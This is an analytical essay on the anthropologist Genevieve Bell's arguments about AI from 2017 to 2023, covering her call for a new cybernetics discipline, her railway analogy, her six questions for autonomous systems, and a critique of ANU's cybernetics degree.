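# Genevieve Bell's public arguments about AI, 2017 to 2023

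## Who Genevieve Bell is and what she means by AI

Genevieve Bell (born 1967) is an Australian cultural anthropologist who spent 18 years at the chipmaker Intel before she joined the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra in 2017. She founded ANU's 3A Institute, a small research and teaching unit, and later its School of Cybernetics. From 2017 to the end of 2023 she spoke and wrote about artificial intelligence for many audiences. Broadly, she argued that AI was about to move out of computers and into lifts, trucks, buildings and power grids, and that no existing profession knew how to manage it there. She repeatedly made three arguments: engineering needs a new branch, people should ask the same few questions about every autonomous system, and the history of AI shows what its founders left out.

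### From anthropology to Intel and back to Canberra

Bell is the daughter of an anthropologist and spent much of her childhood on her mother's field sites, many of them in Aboriginal communities in central and northern Australia. She took her doctorate at Stanford in 1998. According to Dovetail's *The past, present, and future of technology with Genevieve Bell* (2021), her thesis was about the Carlisle Indian Industrial School, a boarding school the US government set up for Native Americans. She expected to become a professor.

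Intel hired her instead. In the version she tells on stage, an engineer in a bar asked her what an anthropologist does, then rang the Bay Area's anthropology departments until Stanford gave him her home number. At Intel she helped build the company's first ethnographic research (spending time with people to see how they live and use things) and its first work on user experience. She spent her last five years there on strategy and foresight. University of Sydney's *Humanities mindset at heart of Silicon Valley disruption* (2016) reports that she told a forum that year her job was "advocating aggressively, constantly and tirelessly for humans" while engineers built new technology. She does much the same in her later talks on AI, for a wider public.

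Brian Schmidt, then the ANU's vice-chancellor, persuaded Bell to return to Australia. He wanted to rethink engineering, and she replied that they should build something new. She joined the university in February 2017. In September, according to the World Economic Forum's *Genevieve Bell*, the ANU launched the Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Institute with Data61, the data-research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. Autonomy, agency and assurance were the topics she thought a new discipline would have to cover. In January 2021 the ANU launched the School of Cybernetics, which grew out of the institute, with Bell as its first director. Cybernetics is the study of control, communication and feedback in machines, living things and societies. Bell was the ANU's vice-chancellor from January 2024 until she resigned in September 2025.

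Bell stayed at Intel after she became a professor. The World Economic Forum's profile, from the institute's early days, lists her as an Intel vice president and senior fellow, and University of Sydney's *Genevieve Bell* gives her the same two titles while she was running the School of Cybernetics. From January 2019 to September 2023 she was also a non-executive director of the Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank. She was open about Intel, joking to one audience that they could still find her there, "but please don't". These posts do not count against her arguments, but Intel sells processors that AI runs on, so one of her employers stood to gain from the spread of AI that she described as coming. That interest is relevant because she usually argues about how to manage that spread and seldom about whether to allow it.

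### The talks and essays

Apart from the Boyer Lectures, which she gave on national radio in 2017, the main items are these.

- 10 November 2017: "Artificial Intelligence: Making a Human Connection", a keynote in Sydney to web designers and developers. The date comes from the conference programme, Web Directions (2017), and the wording from the transcript in Conffab's *Artificial Intelligence*.
- 12 September 2018: the Fay Gale Lecture, "Decolonising Artificial Intelligence?", at the University of New South Wales. The abstract in Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia's *2018 Fay Gale Lecture #1* (2018) promises a set of anthropological "interventions" in how people imagine AI.
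- October 2018: a talk on ethical AI at WIRED25, the anniversary event of the technology magazine *Wired*.
- Mid-2020: an interview with Ginger Gorman for general listeners, in Seriously Social's *Artificial Intelligence*.
- 12 August 2020: Bell's *The 4th Industrial Revolution* (2020), a seminar for the Long Now Foundation, an American organisation that promotes long-term thinking.
- October 2020: Bell's *6 big ethical questions about the future of AI* (2020), a TED talk with close to two million views. The occasion was a TED Salon with the computer maker Dell, and TechNewsWorld's *Artificial Intelligence* places her session within Dell's annual conference, online that year.
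- October 2020: a long conversation with two designers, in UX Podcast's *Digital anthropology*.
- November 2020: Bell's *Why we need a cybernetic future* (2020), an essay for engineers, first published by the Australian Academy of Technology and Engineering.
- 2 February 2021: an essay for general readers in a literary quarterly, Griffith Review's *Touching the future* (2021).
- 29 November 2021: the Garran Oration, Bell's *After the pandemic* (2021), to a conference of public servants in Brisbane.
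- March 2022: an interview with the *Coller Venture Review*, which the university reposted as ANU School of Cybernetics' *The New Cybernetics* (2022).
- September 2023: an interview for business readers with Alice Gibb, in Brunswick Review (2023).

Only the last of these came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so nearly everything Bell says about AI in this record predates the systems most people now mean by the term. She was also lead author of a 2023 report on generative AI for Australia's science minister.

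Most of the items are speeches or conversations, and the same stories recur in them. The Sydney keynote has the same title as one Bell gave in New York a year earlier, *Artificial intelligence* (2016), which Intel sponsored. She told the story of the man in the bar in 2017, in 2018 at a conference of the accounting-software firm Xero, as reported in CIO New Zealand's *The anthropologist asking critical questions around AI*, and again in 2023. When Gorman read out a line about how "the world needs a new way of thinking", Bell said she had written it in 2017. The November 2020 essay repeats the line word for word.

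The details change when Bell retells a story. One of her favourite examples is a set of stone fish traps that Aboriginal people built in the river at Brewarrina, in New South Wales. She told Gorman that they were 40,000 years old. A few months later she told the UX Podcast hosts that archaeologists put their age somewhere between 4,000 and 40,000 years, and the *Griffith Review* essay also says that the age is disputed. A point that she repeats over several years to engineers, designers and public servants is therefore better evidence of what she thinks than the exact words of any one talk.

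### Technologies and the people around them

In her Sydney keynote, Bell began with a list of technologies that engineers would accept as AI, such as machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing, all of which depend on cheap computing power and large data sets. She then said that AI is also "a constellation of social, human, and technical practises", and that this mixture of the human and the technical was where an anthropologist had something to offer.

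One of these practices is deciding what to record. Bell showed the audience a photograph of the wall of a shearing shed in South Australia, covered in names that went back about a hundred years. Someone from the district can read it as a history. The names thin out during the war and again in the drought of the 1970s, and at some point people switched from hand painting to stencils. Google's photo-recognition software classed the wall as graffiti. Bell granted that in a sense it was, but she argued that the software could only draw on what somebody had already turned into data, and nobody had done that with what the locals knew.

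By 2021 she had widened the second half further. In the *Griffith Review* essay, AI includes the films people watch about it, the news they read and the worries they voice. She also writes that AI is "not one AI so much as many", with systems in railway lines, mine sites, lift shafts and food-supply chains. A year later, in the *Coller Venture Review* interview, she complained about stories in which AI is a "singular monolithic thing that takes over".

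She had a good case for the plural. Volvo had been testing autonomous vehicles in Australia, and in her telling the designers had modelled roadside hazards on caribou. That model worked well enough for cows, deer and sometimes wombats, but kangaroos move on two legs, and the car failed to avoid them. If a system reflects the assumptions of the place where it was built, it makes much more sense to ask, as Bell did, whether an AI has a country than to ask what "AI" in general will do to Australia.

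Bell's definition is so broad that it covers almost any software that automates a decision from data, as well as, in another sense, *The Terminator*. She told the Sydney audience that they had already met AI that morning if they had opened Facebook, caught a train or used a banking app, though she conceded that none of this was yet "fully fledged" autonomous machinery. The definition helps remind designers that people made AI and could have made it differently, but she needed a narrower term to decide which machines need a new kind of expert.

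### Cyber-physical systems and going to scale

The narrower term is "cyber-physical system". Bell's essay for engineers defines these as "autonomous systems super-charged by AI and the Internet of Things" (everyday objects with sensors and network connections). She described one more simply to the UX Podcast hosts as a thing with AI at its core. Engineers generally use the term more widely, for any machine in which software senses the physical world and acts on it, including a car's anti-lock brakes, which have no AI in them. Bell's definition keeps the sensing and acting but makes AI central.

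Her stock example is the smart lift. In an ordinary lift, pressing a button calls the lift directly. In the newer kind, passengers choose a floor in the lobby and find no buttons inside the carriage. Their choice goes to a system that has been tracking how everyone in the building moves. If it has learned that certain people go out for coffee at 11:30, a lift may be waiting before they ask for one. Bell told Gorman that she began using lifts as an example partly because science fiction has no tradition of killer lifts, so listeners could think about the machine itself. At a mine in the Pilbara, in Western Australia, she made the same point using the site's driverless dump trucks.

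"Going to scale" is her phrase for what happens when such machines stop being curiosities and whole societies come to depend on them. "I am not talking generalised intelligence and singularity", she wrote in the 2020 essay. She meant the period before any such thing, when AI is good enough for people to build it into many machines, where it will start, "inevitably imperfectly", making decisions that affect people's lives. When Gibb asked in 2023 whether tools like ChatGPT worried her, Bell answered that people who expect robots to kill everyone have grown up on science fiction. That may explain why the fear comes so easily, but it does not show that the fear is mistaken, and she did not design her arguments about scale to settle that question.

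In nearly all her talks, Bell uses steam power as her model for how a technology scales. Thomas Newcomen's 1712 engine stood two storeys high and pumped water out of mines. It took more than a century and many design changes to get from that engine to George and Robert Stephenson's locomotive *Rocket* in 1829. Besides locomotives, a railway needed track, tickets, safety rules and, in Britain, a government that regulated fares so that poorer people could travel.

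Bell finds the effect on clocks the most interesting part of the story. Early in the nineteenth century, each British town set its own time by the sun. Bell told the UX Podcast hosts that London and Glasgow differed by a couple of minutes; the true gap is about a quarter of an hour, which strengthens her point. These differences did not matter when nothing on the road was faster than a horse. But once several trains shared a single track, a disagreement about the time could cause a collision, so the railway companies agreed on a time of their own. For decades travellers had to know both local and railway time, until Parliament made railway time the legal time in 1880. The engine builders had not set out to change how the country told the time, and Bell doubts that Stephenson could have foreseen it. So when she asks what the railway will be if today's AI is the steam engine, she is asking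 which ordinary things, far removed from the technology itself, will have to change to suit it. She said she did not know the answer.

The comparison shows well how much besides the machine has to change when a technology spreads. But Bell was sometimes more confident that AI would spread in this way than an analogy allows. She told the Long Now Foundation that "we know" AI-powered cyber-physical systems will scale. She was more careful with the podcast hosts, telling them that history was useful for framing better questions but did not supply answers.

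She also told them that drones, autonomous vehicles, smart buildings, the new electricity grid and AI are "all the same conversation". This seems slightly at odds with the claim that AI is many things and not one. The two are compatible if the systems differ but managing them takes largely the same skills. Her case for a new profession depends on that assumption, which is a substantial one because lifts, aircraft and power grids already have their own engineers and inspectors.

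## Why she called for a new branch of engineering

Bell based her case for a new profession on history. In her telling, every big wave of technology since the eighteenth century grew into a system that nobody yet knew how to run, and people then founded a new field to run it. She argued that AI is the next such wave and needs a new field too. She made this argument most fully in her Sydney keynote of November 2017, two months after she founded the 3A Institute to try to act on it.

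### The argument in steps

Bell criticised a chart that the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, had published about two years earlier. It divides the last 250 years into four industrial revolutions: steam and mechanisation, then electricity and mass production, then electronics and computing, and now cyber-physical systems. According to the transcript from Conffab, she found the chart "really troubling" because there was "not a human in sight". She also disliked how soothing it was, because a reader could conclude that workers had lost their jobs three times before and that everything had turned out fine.

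She wanted to put back what people had done about each wave. With that restored, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A technology that scales stops being a collection of machines and becomes a system. Steam engines led to trains, trains to railways, and railways to whole transport systems.
2. The people who are good at making the machines are not the right people to run the system.
3. In each earlier wave, somebody responded by creating a new body of knowledge: engineering, then business, then computer science.
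4. AI, connected sensors and big data are close to becoming a system of this kind.
5. Somebody should therefore create a new body of knowledge for it.

Bell's argument depends heavily on the claim that the people who make a system cannot run it, but she supported this only with quick comparisons. She said that people who understand steel under pressure should not be managing trains, bookkeepers should not be managing stock options, and electrical engineers should not be programming computers. She then told the computer scientists in the room that they might not be the people the world needed next, "or not the only people". If computer scientists are the wrong people, there is a job for a new profession. But if they only lack some knowledge, a company could hire a lawyer and an anthropologist to work with them.

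### Three founding stories

She offers three stories as evidence that new systems produce new fields. She tells them well, but much in them is wrong.

Bell's example for engineering was the École Polytechnique in Paris, which she called the first school of engineering on the planet. She said it opened in 1794, less than six months after the king's death, because a republic without a king or priests wanted to base its authority on science. In fact, the revolutionaries executed Louis XVI in January 1793, almost two years before teaching began in December 1794. Robespierre's death does fit her timing. France had also had a school for road and bridge engineers, the École des Ponts et Chaussées, since 1747. Bell said the new school taught philosophy, ethics, law and English literature alongside science. But standard histories describe a first programme of mathematics, physics, chemistry and drawing,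 which the founders designed for a country at war and short of engineers.

Steam is a bigger problem for her argument, because the École Polytechnique did not grow out of the steam engine. Steam power came into wide use in Britain, where the people who built the railways mostly learned on the job. George Stephenson, who could not read until he was about eighteen, learned about engines at collieries. King's College London began teaching engineering in 1838, when railways were already running. When Parliament set up a railway inspectorate in 1840, the government staffed it with officers of the Royal Engineers, an army corps that had existed for more than a century. So in Bell's favourite example, an older profession took on much of the work of keeping the new system safe.

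Her business example is more accurate. Joseph Wharton, a Philadelphia metals manufacturer, gave the University of Pennsylvania $100,000 in 1881 to found the Wharton School. Bell said that he asked for a better bookkeeper and the university's president talked him into something grander, but the grander idea was Wharton's own. He sent the trustees a plan for teaching finance, taxation and commercial law, and he required the school to teach the case for protective tariffs, which helped manufacturers like him. The true story would have supported Bell's argument better, because she told the same audience to ask who funds a technology and in whose interests.

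Her story of how computer science began has the most mistakes, and it matters most because her own plan resembles it. She says the US government was unhappy about buying computers that ran only their makers' languages, so it asked the Stanford mathematician George Forsythe for a curriculum. In her account, he presented it to a thousand people in San Francisco in December 1968, and they went home and started computer science departments.

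Forsythe was an influential champion of the subject, but a committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), chaired by William Atchison, wrote Curriculum 68 and published it in March 1968. Purdue had opened a computer science department in 1962 and Stanford in 1965. Bell lists COBOL among the computer makers' proprietary languages, but the Defense Department had sponsored it in 1959 to remedy that problem by giving different companies' machines a common language. About a thousand people did gather in San Francisco in December 1968 to see Douglas Engelbart demonstrate the computer mouse, and she may have merged the two events. She also said that the ACM updates the curriculum every two years, but major revisions have come roughly once a decade.

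### What survives the corrections

The wrong dates do little to weaken Bell's argument. Universities did end up teaching engineering, business and computer science as separate subjects, and each developed alongside technologies and companies for which older forms of training were no longer enough. So a modest version of her argument still holds. If AI spreads through the physical world, people will probably need some training that they could not get in 2017.

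In both computer science and French engineering, the curriculum came after a good deal of practice and mostly organized it. Purdue was teaching computer science six years before the ACM committee finished its curriculum, and France was training engineers half a century before the École Polytechnique existed. Neither case fits the picture of a founder who spots a gap, writes the curriculum and sends it out. This is a problem for anyone who plans to write the curriculum for a field that has hardly any practitioners yet.

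Bell also picked only cases in which a new field appeared. Electricity is the obvious technology of the chart's second revolution, but she chose business instead. Electrical engineering started inside an existing subject, since the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began teaching it in the physics department in 1882 and didn't give it a separate department until 1902. Computer networking changed daily life at least as much as the production line did, yet it remained part of computer science and electrical engineering. A fair test of her pattern would also count the technologies that older fields absorbed.

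Older fields might have been able to absorb AI in lifts and trucks. In her 2020 essay for engineers, Bell listed the gaps she had in mind. Lawyers were trying to regulate technologies they did not understand. Programmers were unsure how machines would act on the output of their algorithms, and engineers were putting driverless vehicles on roads without understanding the social and political side of transport. These gaps are real, but in each case members of an existing profession need to know more. Systems engineers already studied whole systems, human-factors specialists studied the people in them, and safety engineers studied how they fail. In 2020 the standards organisation UL published UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles. Its lead author, Philip Koopman, was a computer engineer who had spent years on safety-critical software, and he did not need a new discipline to write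 it. Bell could fairly reply that a safety standard leaves out much of what she cares about, such as whether a town wants driverless vehicles at all, though town planners and elected councils are used to questions like that.

Other researchers saw a similar gap and proposed something less ambitious. "Machine behaviour", a 2019 *Nature* paper by Iyad Rahwan and 22 colleagues, called for a science of how AI systems act. They pointed out that most of the people who study these systems also build them, and that builders tend to check whether a machine performs its set task well. They wanted biologists, economists and psychologists to help study machines by observation and experiment, much as they study animals and people. They borrowed four questions from the biologist Niko Tinbergen: what mechanism produces a behaviour, how it develops, what function it serves and how it evolved. Researchers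 could ask these about a single machine, a group of machines, or machines and people together. To study a news-ranking algorithm, for instance, they could create accounts with different reading histories and compare what each receives, without seeing the code.

Rahwan's proposal, the study of machine behaviour, would tell people what a machine does. Bell wanted practitioners who could decide what a machine should be allowed to do and then build, run and eventually retire it. A researcher studying machine behaviour could show that a smart lift makes the tenants on some floors wait longer, but the building's owner would still have to decide what to do about it. Rahwan's proposal was still the safer of the two, because it needed no new profession and worked for software as well as for lifts, so researchers could apply it to chatbots as soon as these appeared.

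### The five-year plan and the degree

Bell gave herself two years to review the literature and make sense of the field, and three more to get a curriculum "out to the planet". She called the field a new applied science, said she did not know its name, and organised it around autonomy, agency and assurance. The ANU then invited applications for a master's degree, also unnamed, and by Bell's count 173 people applied. The first 16 students started in 2019. *Inside ANU's School of Cybernetics*, an article in the student newspaper Woroni, reports that all 16 had tax-free scholarships of A$50,000. The number of applicants is therefore better evidence of curiosity about the degree than of how many people would pay for it.

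By the end of 2020 Bell was calling the field cybernetics, a name she took from the 1940s. In the 2020 essay she still wanted people who could "design, build, scale, manage, regulate and decommission" cyber-physical systems, which is recognisably engineering. A year later, in her oration to public servants, she presented cybernetics as a way to see supply chains and vaccine programmes as systems, and recommended the habits of long conversations, tolerance for disagreement, and ideas loose enough for other people to adapt. She still spoke of "a new type of engineer" in the 2022 interview that ANU School of Cybernetics reposted. But these habits would suit almost any manager and do not define a branch of engineering, and by then it was hard to say what a graduate could be licensed to do.

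The degree has stayed small. In mid-2026 the journalist Julie Hare published leaked internal figures in The Hare Report's *Inside cybernetics, ANU-style*. Since 2019, 121 people had enrolled, or about 15 a year, and 89 had graduated. Fifteen students were enrolled at the time, and another eight were active but not enrolled that semester. If the 121 include those 23, only nine people, or about 7 per cent, had left without the degree, well below the 30 per cent dropout rate Hare draws from the figures.

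The school's finances are harder to explain away. According to documents that Hare saw, in 2023 the whole school took in A$258,000 and cost about A$7 million, with the equivalent of 28 full-time students. That works out at A$237,000 a student, though teaching alone must have cost less because the school also does research. A former senior academic told Hare that a university can reasonably subsidise a course for strategic reasons, and that in this case the School of Computing was making the profit, which means computer scientists were helping to fund their intended successors.

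The grades don't help anyone judge the course either. An anonymous whistleblower calculated that 91 per cent of grades from 2019 to 2024 were high distinctions, the top grade, and that nobody failed. The ANU told Woroni that small cohorts "often have higher grades". That may be so, but an employer learns very little from a top mark that nearly everyone gets. *Cybernetics marking anomaly concerns, Academic Board* (Fenwicke, 2025), a freedom of information request, asked the university for its records on the matter and for student and scholarship numbers. The university formally notified Fenwicke that it might refuse the request on practical grounds, and treated it as withdrawn when she did not answer within 14 days.

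No independent evaluation of the master's degree seems to be public. The nearest thing is a 2025 review, after which the degree kept its accreditation for another five years. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (2025) quotes review notes that call the course "absolutely exemplary", but doesn't name the reviewers. The evidence on graduates also comes mostly from the school. It lists senior roles in digital technology, data and AI, in governments, non-profits and companies, as well as doctorates elsewhere, but gives no numbers. The alumni in the 2025 round-up include an award-winning science communicator and someone featured in a television series about people from the Asia-Pacific who made new lives in Australia. The school's first two doctoral students had graduated by January 2026. One of them, who had a background in technology and human rights law, now works at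 Cornell University on AI governance and how people interact with AI, according to the school's *First Cybernetics PhD Graduates* (2026).

The master's was still running in late 2026, and the school had closed applications for a 2027 intake of at most 20. The school advertises it as the only master's in applied cybernetics in the world, but this counts against the original plan. Bell admired how people from many universities took the same computer science curriculum home and used it. Nine years after she promised a curriculum for the whole planet, no other university appears to have adopted hers as a degree.

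### The AI that went to scale

In her 2020 essay, Bell set general intelligence aside and expected AI to be used at scale in machines and vehicles instead. This was a reasonable guess, because driverless trucks were already working in Australian mines. But there was also some evidence against it. Five months before her essay came out, OpenAI had released GPT-3, a single language model that could translate, summarise and write simple programs.

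ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and by October 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users. Software agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, came next. AI also spread through the physical world, but much more slowly, with driverless taxis in several cities.

The railway comparison may have misled her here. Railways need track and smart lifts need refitted buildings, but a chatbot needed only the phones and internet connections that people already had, so it could reach a huge number of people before any institution had prepared for it. Managing it is also different, because a language model will attempt almost anything a user types. Engineers know what job a lift does and can list many of the ways it might fail, but such a list is much harder to write for a language model. Bell had good reason to avoid an argument about superhuman minds, but by setting general intelligence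 aside she also set aside the kind of system that later arrived, which does many kinds of work without being superhuman at all of them.

Her complaint that nobody had trained to manage AI applies to chatbots as well as to trucks, so chatbots do not invalidate her argument. The school has adjusted, and in 2025 it ran a workshop called My First LLM, in which teachers, school students and public servants learned how large language models work. The workshop was useful public education, but it fell far short of establishing a profession.

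In early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, Bell was one of four lead authors on a Rapid Response Information Report, a short expert briefing for the Australian government. For this report, *Generative AI*, Bell, Thomas and colleagues drew on 24 expert contributors and seven peer reviewers. They considered the opportunities and risks over two, five and ten years, and what other advanced economies were doing. They warned that a few large companies, mostly American, controlled most of the resources for building generative AI systems. They judged Australia fairly strong in robotics, computer vision and the governance of AI, and relatively weak in language models. The 3A Institute had focused on much the same strengths. Because the report had so many contributors, it is poor evidence of Bell's own views.

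Her own remarks that year were more tentative. She dismissed killer robots as science fiction, and she told Gibb (2023), in *The Cyberneticist*, that AI was in its "very early days" and therefore hard to judge. She worried that people who break thinking into small pieces for a machine grow careless about how the pieces fit back together, as if they talked about food by listing ingredients and never mentioned the dish. She did not say in either of her September 2023 interviews whether ChatGPT had changed her view of what would go to scale first.

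Bell's most concrete argument was about energy. In Thriving on Overload's *Genevieve Bell on the history and relevance of Cybernetics* (2023), a podcast interview, she welcomed the fact that people were discussing the energy use of generative AI far more than they had for earlier systems. She said society did not have enough electricity or water to automate everything, so it would have to be more selective. Her railway comparison fits AI's physical infrastructure better than it fits the chatbot on someone's phone, because someone has to build the data centres that run the chatbot and supply them with power and cooling water.

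## The questions she puts to autonomous systems

Bell had questions for her new discipline before it had a name or a curriculum. She started with three in 2017 and had six by 2020. She intended people to ask them about any autonomous system, whether a lift, a truck or a power grid.

### From three questions to six

Bell took her method from anthropology. In her 2017 Sydney keynote she borrowed from James Spradley, an American anthropologist whose 1979 book on interviewing sorts questions by purpose. Descriptive questions get people to describe their world in their own words, structural questions get them to explain how they organise it, and contrast questions get them to explain how they differ from other people. The interviewer keeps these categories in mind but has no fixed script. Bell then pretended to interview AI, asking what its name meant, who had raised it, how it spent its day and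 what it dreamed of.

Spradley's method suits someone who wants to understand a stranger. An ethnographer doesn't have to approve or reject the person being interviewed, but a building owner looking at a new lift has to decide whether to buy it. Much of the difficulty with Bell's list comes from this difference between understanding something and making a decision about it.

At the end of the keynote, according to the Conffab transcript, Bell named three "vectors" for the new field: autonomy, agency and assurance. Measurement came next, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Public Sector* (2018), a keynote to public servants in Canberra that March, where she asked how governments should judge whether AI was succeeding. She also asked where a robot would sit on the organisation chart and how to train the workforce, but neither question became a separate item on the later list.

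By September 2018 she was close to five. Computerworld's *What is it going to feel like when technology is making decisions* reports that she asked a conference in Brisbane whether machines would run around with free will, who would set their rules, how anyone would know they were safe and how to measure them. The headline supplies a fifth question, about how living with them will feel. At WIRED25 a month later she presented five questions, the original three plus metrics and interfaces. For the 2020 TED talk she added intent and called the metrics "indicators", which gave her three As and three Is:

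1. **Autonomy:** can the system operate without a prearranged set of rules?
2. **Agency:** how far may it act without people, and who sets and can override the limits?
3. **Assurance:** how would anyone know that it is safe and lawful, and who is liable if it isn't?
4. **Interfaces:** how will people, and other machines, deal with it?
5. **Indicators:** what would show that it is working well?
6. **Intent:** what is it for, and who decided that?

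### Autonomy and agency

In the TED talk Bell used a lift in Bligh Street, Sydney, as an example of partial autonomy. It goes up and down by itself but can't leave the building. In 2017 she had warned that "autonomy" was a loaded word that Western philosophers had tied to consciousness for 2,000 years and that some other cultures did not use at all. She also noticed how easily people replace "autonomous vehicle" with "self-driving car", a term that implies the car has a self.

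A building manager needs a plainer answer, such as a list of the decisions the lift makes without a person, showing which follow fixed rules and which depend on patterns in data. A lack of buttons inside the lift is weak evidence that it is autonomous. Leo Port, a Sydney engineer and later the city's lord mayor, patented a lift system in 1961 in which passengers chose their floor before boarding, long before any lift learned from data. A lift that groups passengers by destination under a fixed rule is not autonomous in Bell's sense, but one that waits upstairs at 11:30 because its software has learned that people go out for coffee then is slightly autonomous. The question is worth asking because the two may look identical from the lobby.

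To explain agency, Bell compared machines with teenagers, who are people in their own right but may not vote or drink. In her lift example, she pointed to the red keyhole that lets emergency crews take control. If software runs the lift, she asked, where is the key, and who gets to use it? A usable answer would include the limits, who sets them and who can override them. It might include a maximum waiting time and proof that no software fault can block the firefighters' key.

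Passengers in a lift without buttons also give up some control. If they change their minds once inside, they have to get out and choose again, where in an ordinary lift they could press another button. They also can't tell why the system sent them to one car when another was standing open. Bell's question is about the machine's agency, but a full answer would also cover whose choices the machine has replaced.

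### Assurance and the law

Assurance is the broadest of the six. In 2017 it covered safety, liability, risk, trust and privacy, and by 2020 Bell had added ethics, public policy, law and whether anyone can explain what the system did. According to Computerworld, she asked at the Brisbane conference for "the moral equivalent of the L plate", the sign that learner drivers display in Australia. The comparison is a good one because learner drivers are also supervised and tested. The bumper stickers she mentioned on driverless cars in California only warned people that the cars were driverless.

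Anyone using the list would have to split assurance into separate questions, because "Is it safe?" and "Who pays if it isn't?" need different evidence from different people. For the lift, a usable answer would include an inspection certificate for the brakes and doors, a log recording why a car skipped a floor, and a contract setting out who is liable. It would also cover privacy. The software needs data on how many people leave each floor and when, but not their names, so the owner could promise to store only the counts.

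Bell said in the Seriously Social interview that existing law covers many new systems, and that driverless vehicles are not exempt from the safety rules for cars. But she thought privacy law needed to change because, for example, a contact-tracing app can expose someone who never agreed to use it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also builds partly on older law. It refers to existing product rules, including those for lifts, and classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component that needs outside inspection. Software that only chooses which lift car to send would probably fall outside that class.

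She also told her Sydney audience not to expect a single world standard for AI, since countries had never agreed on one for electricity or currency. She has been right so far. The EU has a binding law, while the US federal government relies largely on voluntary commitments. Engineers have agreed on some international standards, including one from 2023 for managing AI, but companies can usually choose whether to follow them. Buyers therefore have to find out where a system came from. Bell made this point to the public servants, who might buy software trained abroad on data that did not fit Australian values or laws.

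Bell repeatedly raised decommissioning in discussions of AI ethics, where it is easy to leave out. She told Gorman that designing a system includes planning how to decommission it, "because these things are not built forever". Lift machinery can run for decades, but the software supplier may end support much sooner. The owner should know from the start how the lift will run without the software's predictions and who will delete the records of people's movements.

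### Interfaces and intent

On interfaces, Bell asks whether people will talk to these systems, whether the systems will talk to people, and what happens when the systems talk to each other. The lift's interface is a keypad in the lobby. A usable answer would cover what information the keypad gives passengers, whether a blind passenger can use it, and how passengers can report being sent to the wrong place.

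The stakes are higher in a vehicle. Bell gave her Canberra keynote just after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. She said that little was known, but suggested that computers hand control back too fast for people, who cannot take over in microseconds. Federal investigators later found that the software had detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. It did not warn the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, until the last fraction of a second. The content and timing of the car's warnings mattered more in this crash than the slow human reactions Bell described. That is still a question about interfaces, and a designer could answer it by setting a minimum warning time.

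Intent is about what someone built the system to do and who thought it was a good idea. For the lift, the owner may want to save electricity or to move more people through fewer shafts, which leaves more floor space to rent. The tenants mostly want to get to their desks. A usable answer would identify whose aim comes first when these conflict, and who is worse off as a result.

Two examples in Bell's 2018 keynote show why a statement of good intentions is not enough. She described an American dating site whose founder believed that men only liked women shorter than themselves, so he built that rule into the matching. He was trying to help people find partners but had mistaken his own taste for everyone's. She also imagined a government using AI to set fair salaries. If it trained the software on past salaries, the software would preserve the gender pay gap that the government wanted to close.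 Anyone asking about intent should therefore compare a system's stated purpose with what it does.

### Efficiency and energy

On indicators, Bell mainly argues that people have measured technology by efficiency and productivity for 200 years largely out of habit. She told Gorman that people have imposed these values on their systems, and that the early steam engines looked good beside a coal mine only if nobody counted the pollution. In Canberra she described a Royal Shakespeare Company production of *The Tempest*, made with Intel's help, that used live motion capture to make Ariel fly. Nobody would judge it by how much time it saved. She suggested efficacy, engagement and creativity as other measures, and in the TED talk she added safety, responsibility and sustainability. She also drew sustainability from the Brewarrina fish traps.

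Bell's example of a government choosing a better measure was Germany, which she said would not allow driverless cars until they met a safety standard for pedestrians rather than drivers. The German ethics commission's 2017 rules differ slightly. They make approval depend on automated driving causing less harm overall than human driving, and they separately forbid sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk. The actual rule is more useful than Bell's version because it includes a comparison with human drivers, and a regulator can count how many people they hurt.

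Efficiency can be partly defended against Bell's criticism, because it only compares what people get with what they put in. Her real complaint is about what they choose to count. A lift owner could measure electricity per trip, the average wait on the worst-served floor and the share of passengers who have to start again. Bell is right that the owner should look at all of these. If a new lift used a tenth less electricity but made the top floor wait 20 seconds longer, these measures would show the trade-off, but someone would still have to decide whether it was worth making.

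Her own warning about energy also depends on efficiency. In the Griffith Review essay she cites a 2018 *Nature* feature by Nicola Jones, which put the electricity use of the world's data centres at over 200 terawatt-hours a year, about 1 per cent of global demand. Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026) gives about 485 terawatt-hours for 2025. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency projects roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase.

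The 2018 figure covered every kind of data centre at a time when AI was a small part of their work, so it was weak evidence about AI. For most of the 2010s, better equipment kept consumption almost flat. Eric Masanet and colleagues calculated in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020) that data centres used only 6 per cent more electricity in 2018 than in 2010, although their computing had grown by about 550 per cent. Demand then grew faster than efficiency, which supports her worry. A good indicator for AI would therefore track total electricity as well as electricity per task, because the total can rise for years even as each task uses less.

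### The objection that questions decide nothing

Bell's list of six questions does not include criteria for an acceptable answer, an order of priority or a rule about who has to answer. Two people can ask all six about a lift, give opposite answers and have no way to settle the disagreement. A company could discuss them thoughtfully and still install what it had planned. *Six ethical questions to ask when designing AI* (James, 2024) presents the questions as guidance but gives no sample answers.

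Bell ended her Canberra keynote by leaving her questions to a panel. Asked how to measure success, Tatham Oddie of the software firm Readify said that organisations should keep their existing goals. Charles McHardie, chief information officer of the Department of Human Services, counted the thumbs-up his chatbots received. James Kavanagh of Microsoft thought that choosing metrics was a human way of looking at the problem, because a machine-learning system optimises across tens of thousands of parameters. A public servant in the audience noticed the flaw in this argument. People still choose what the system optimises for, and a car that optimises only for the fastest route is dangerous to anyone in its way. The discussion of Bell's question exposed this mistake but did not require anyone to correct it.

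McHardie's department was running Robodebt at the time, a scheme that automatically calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income across fortnights. The transcript doesn't mention it. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. The scheme had wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people. Robodebt followed a crude fixed rule, so it barely counts as autonomous in Bell's sense, but her question about assurance, which includes the law, applied directly to what was wrong with it. Asking that question would have helped only if someone with the power to stop the scheme had insisted on an answer.

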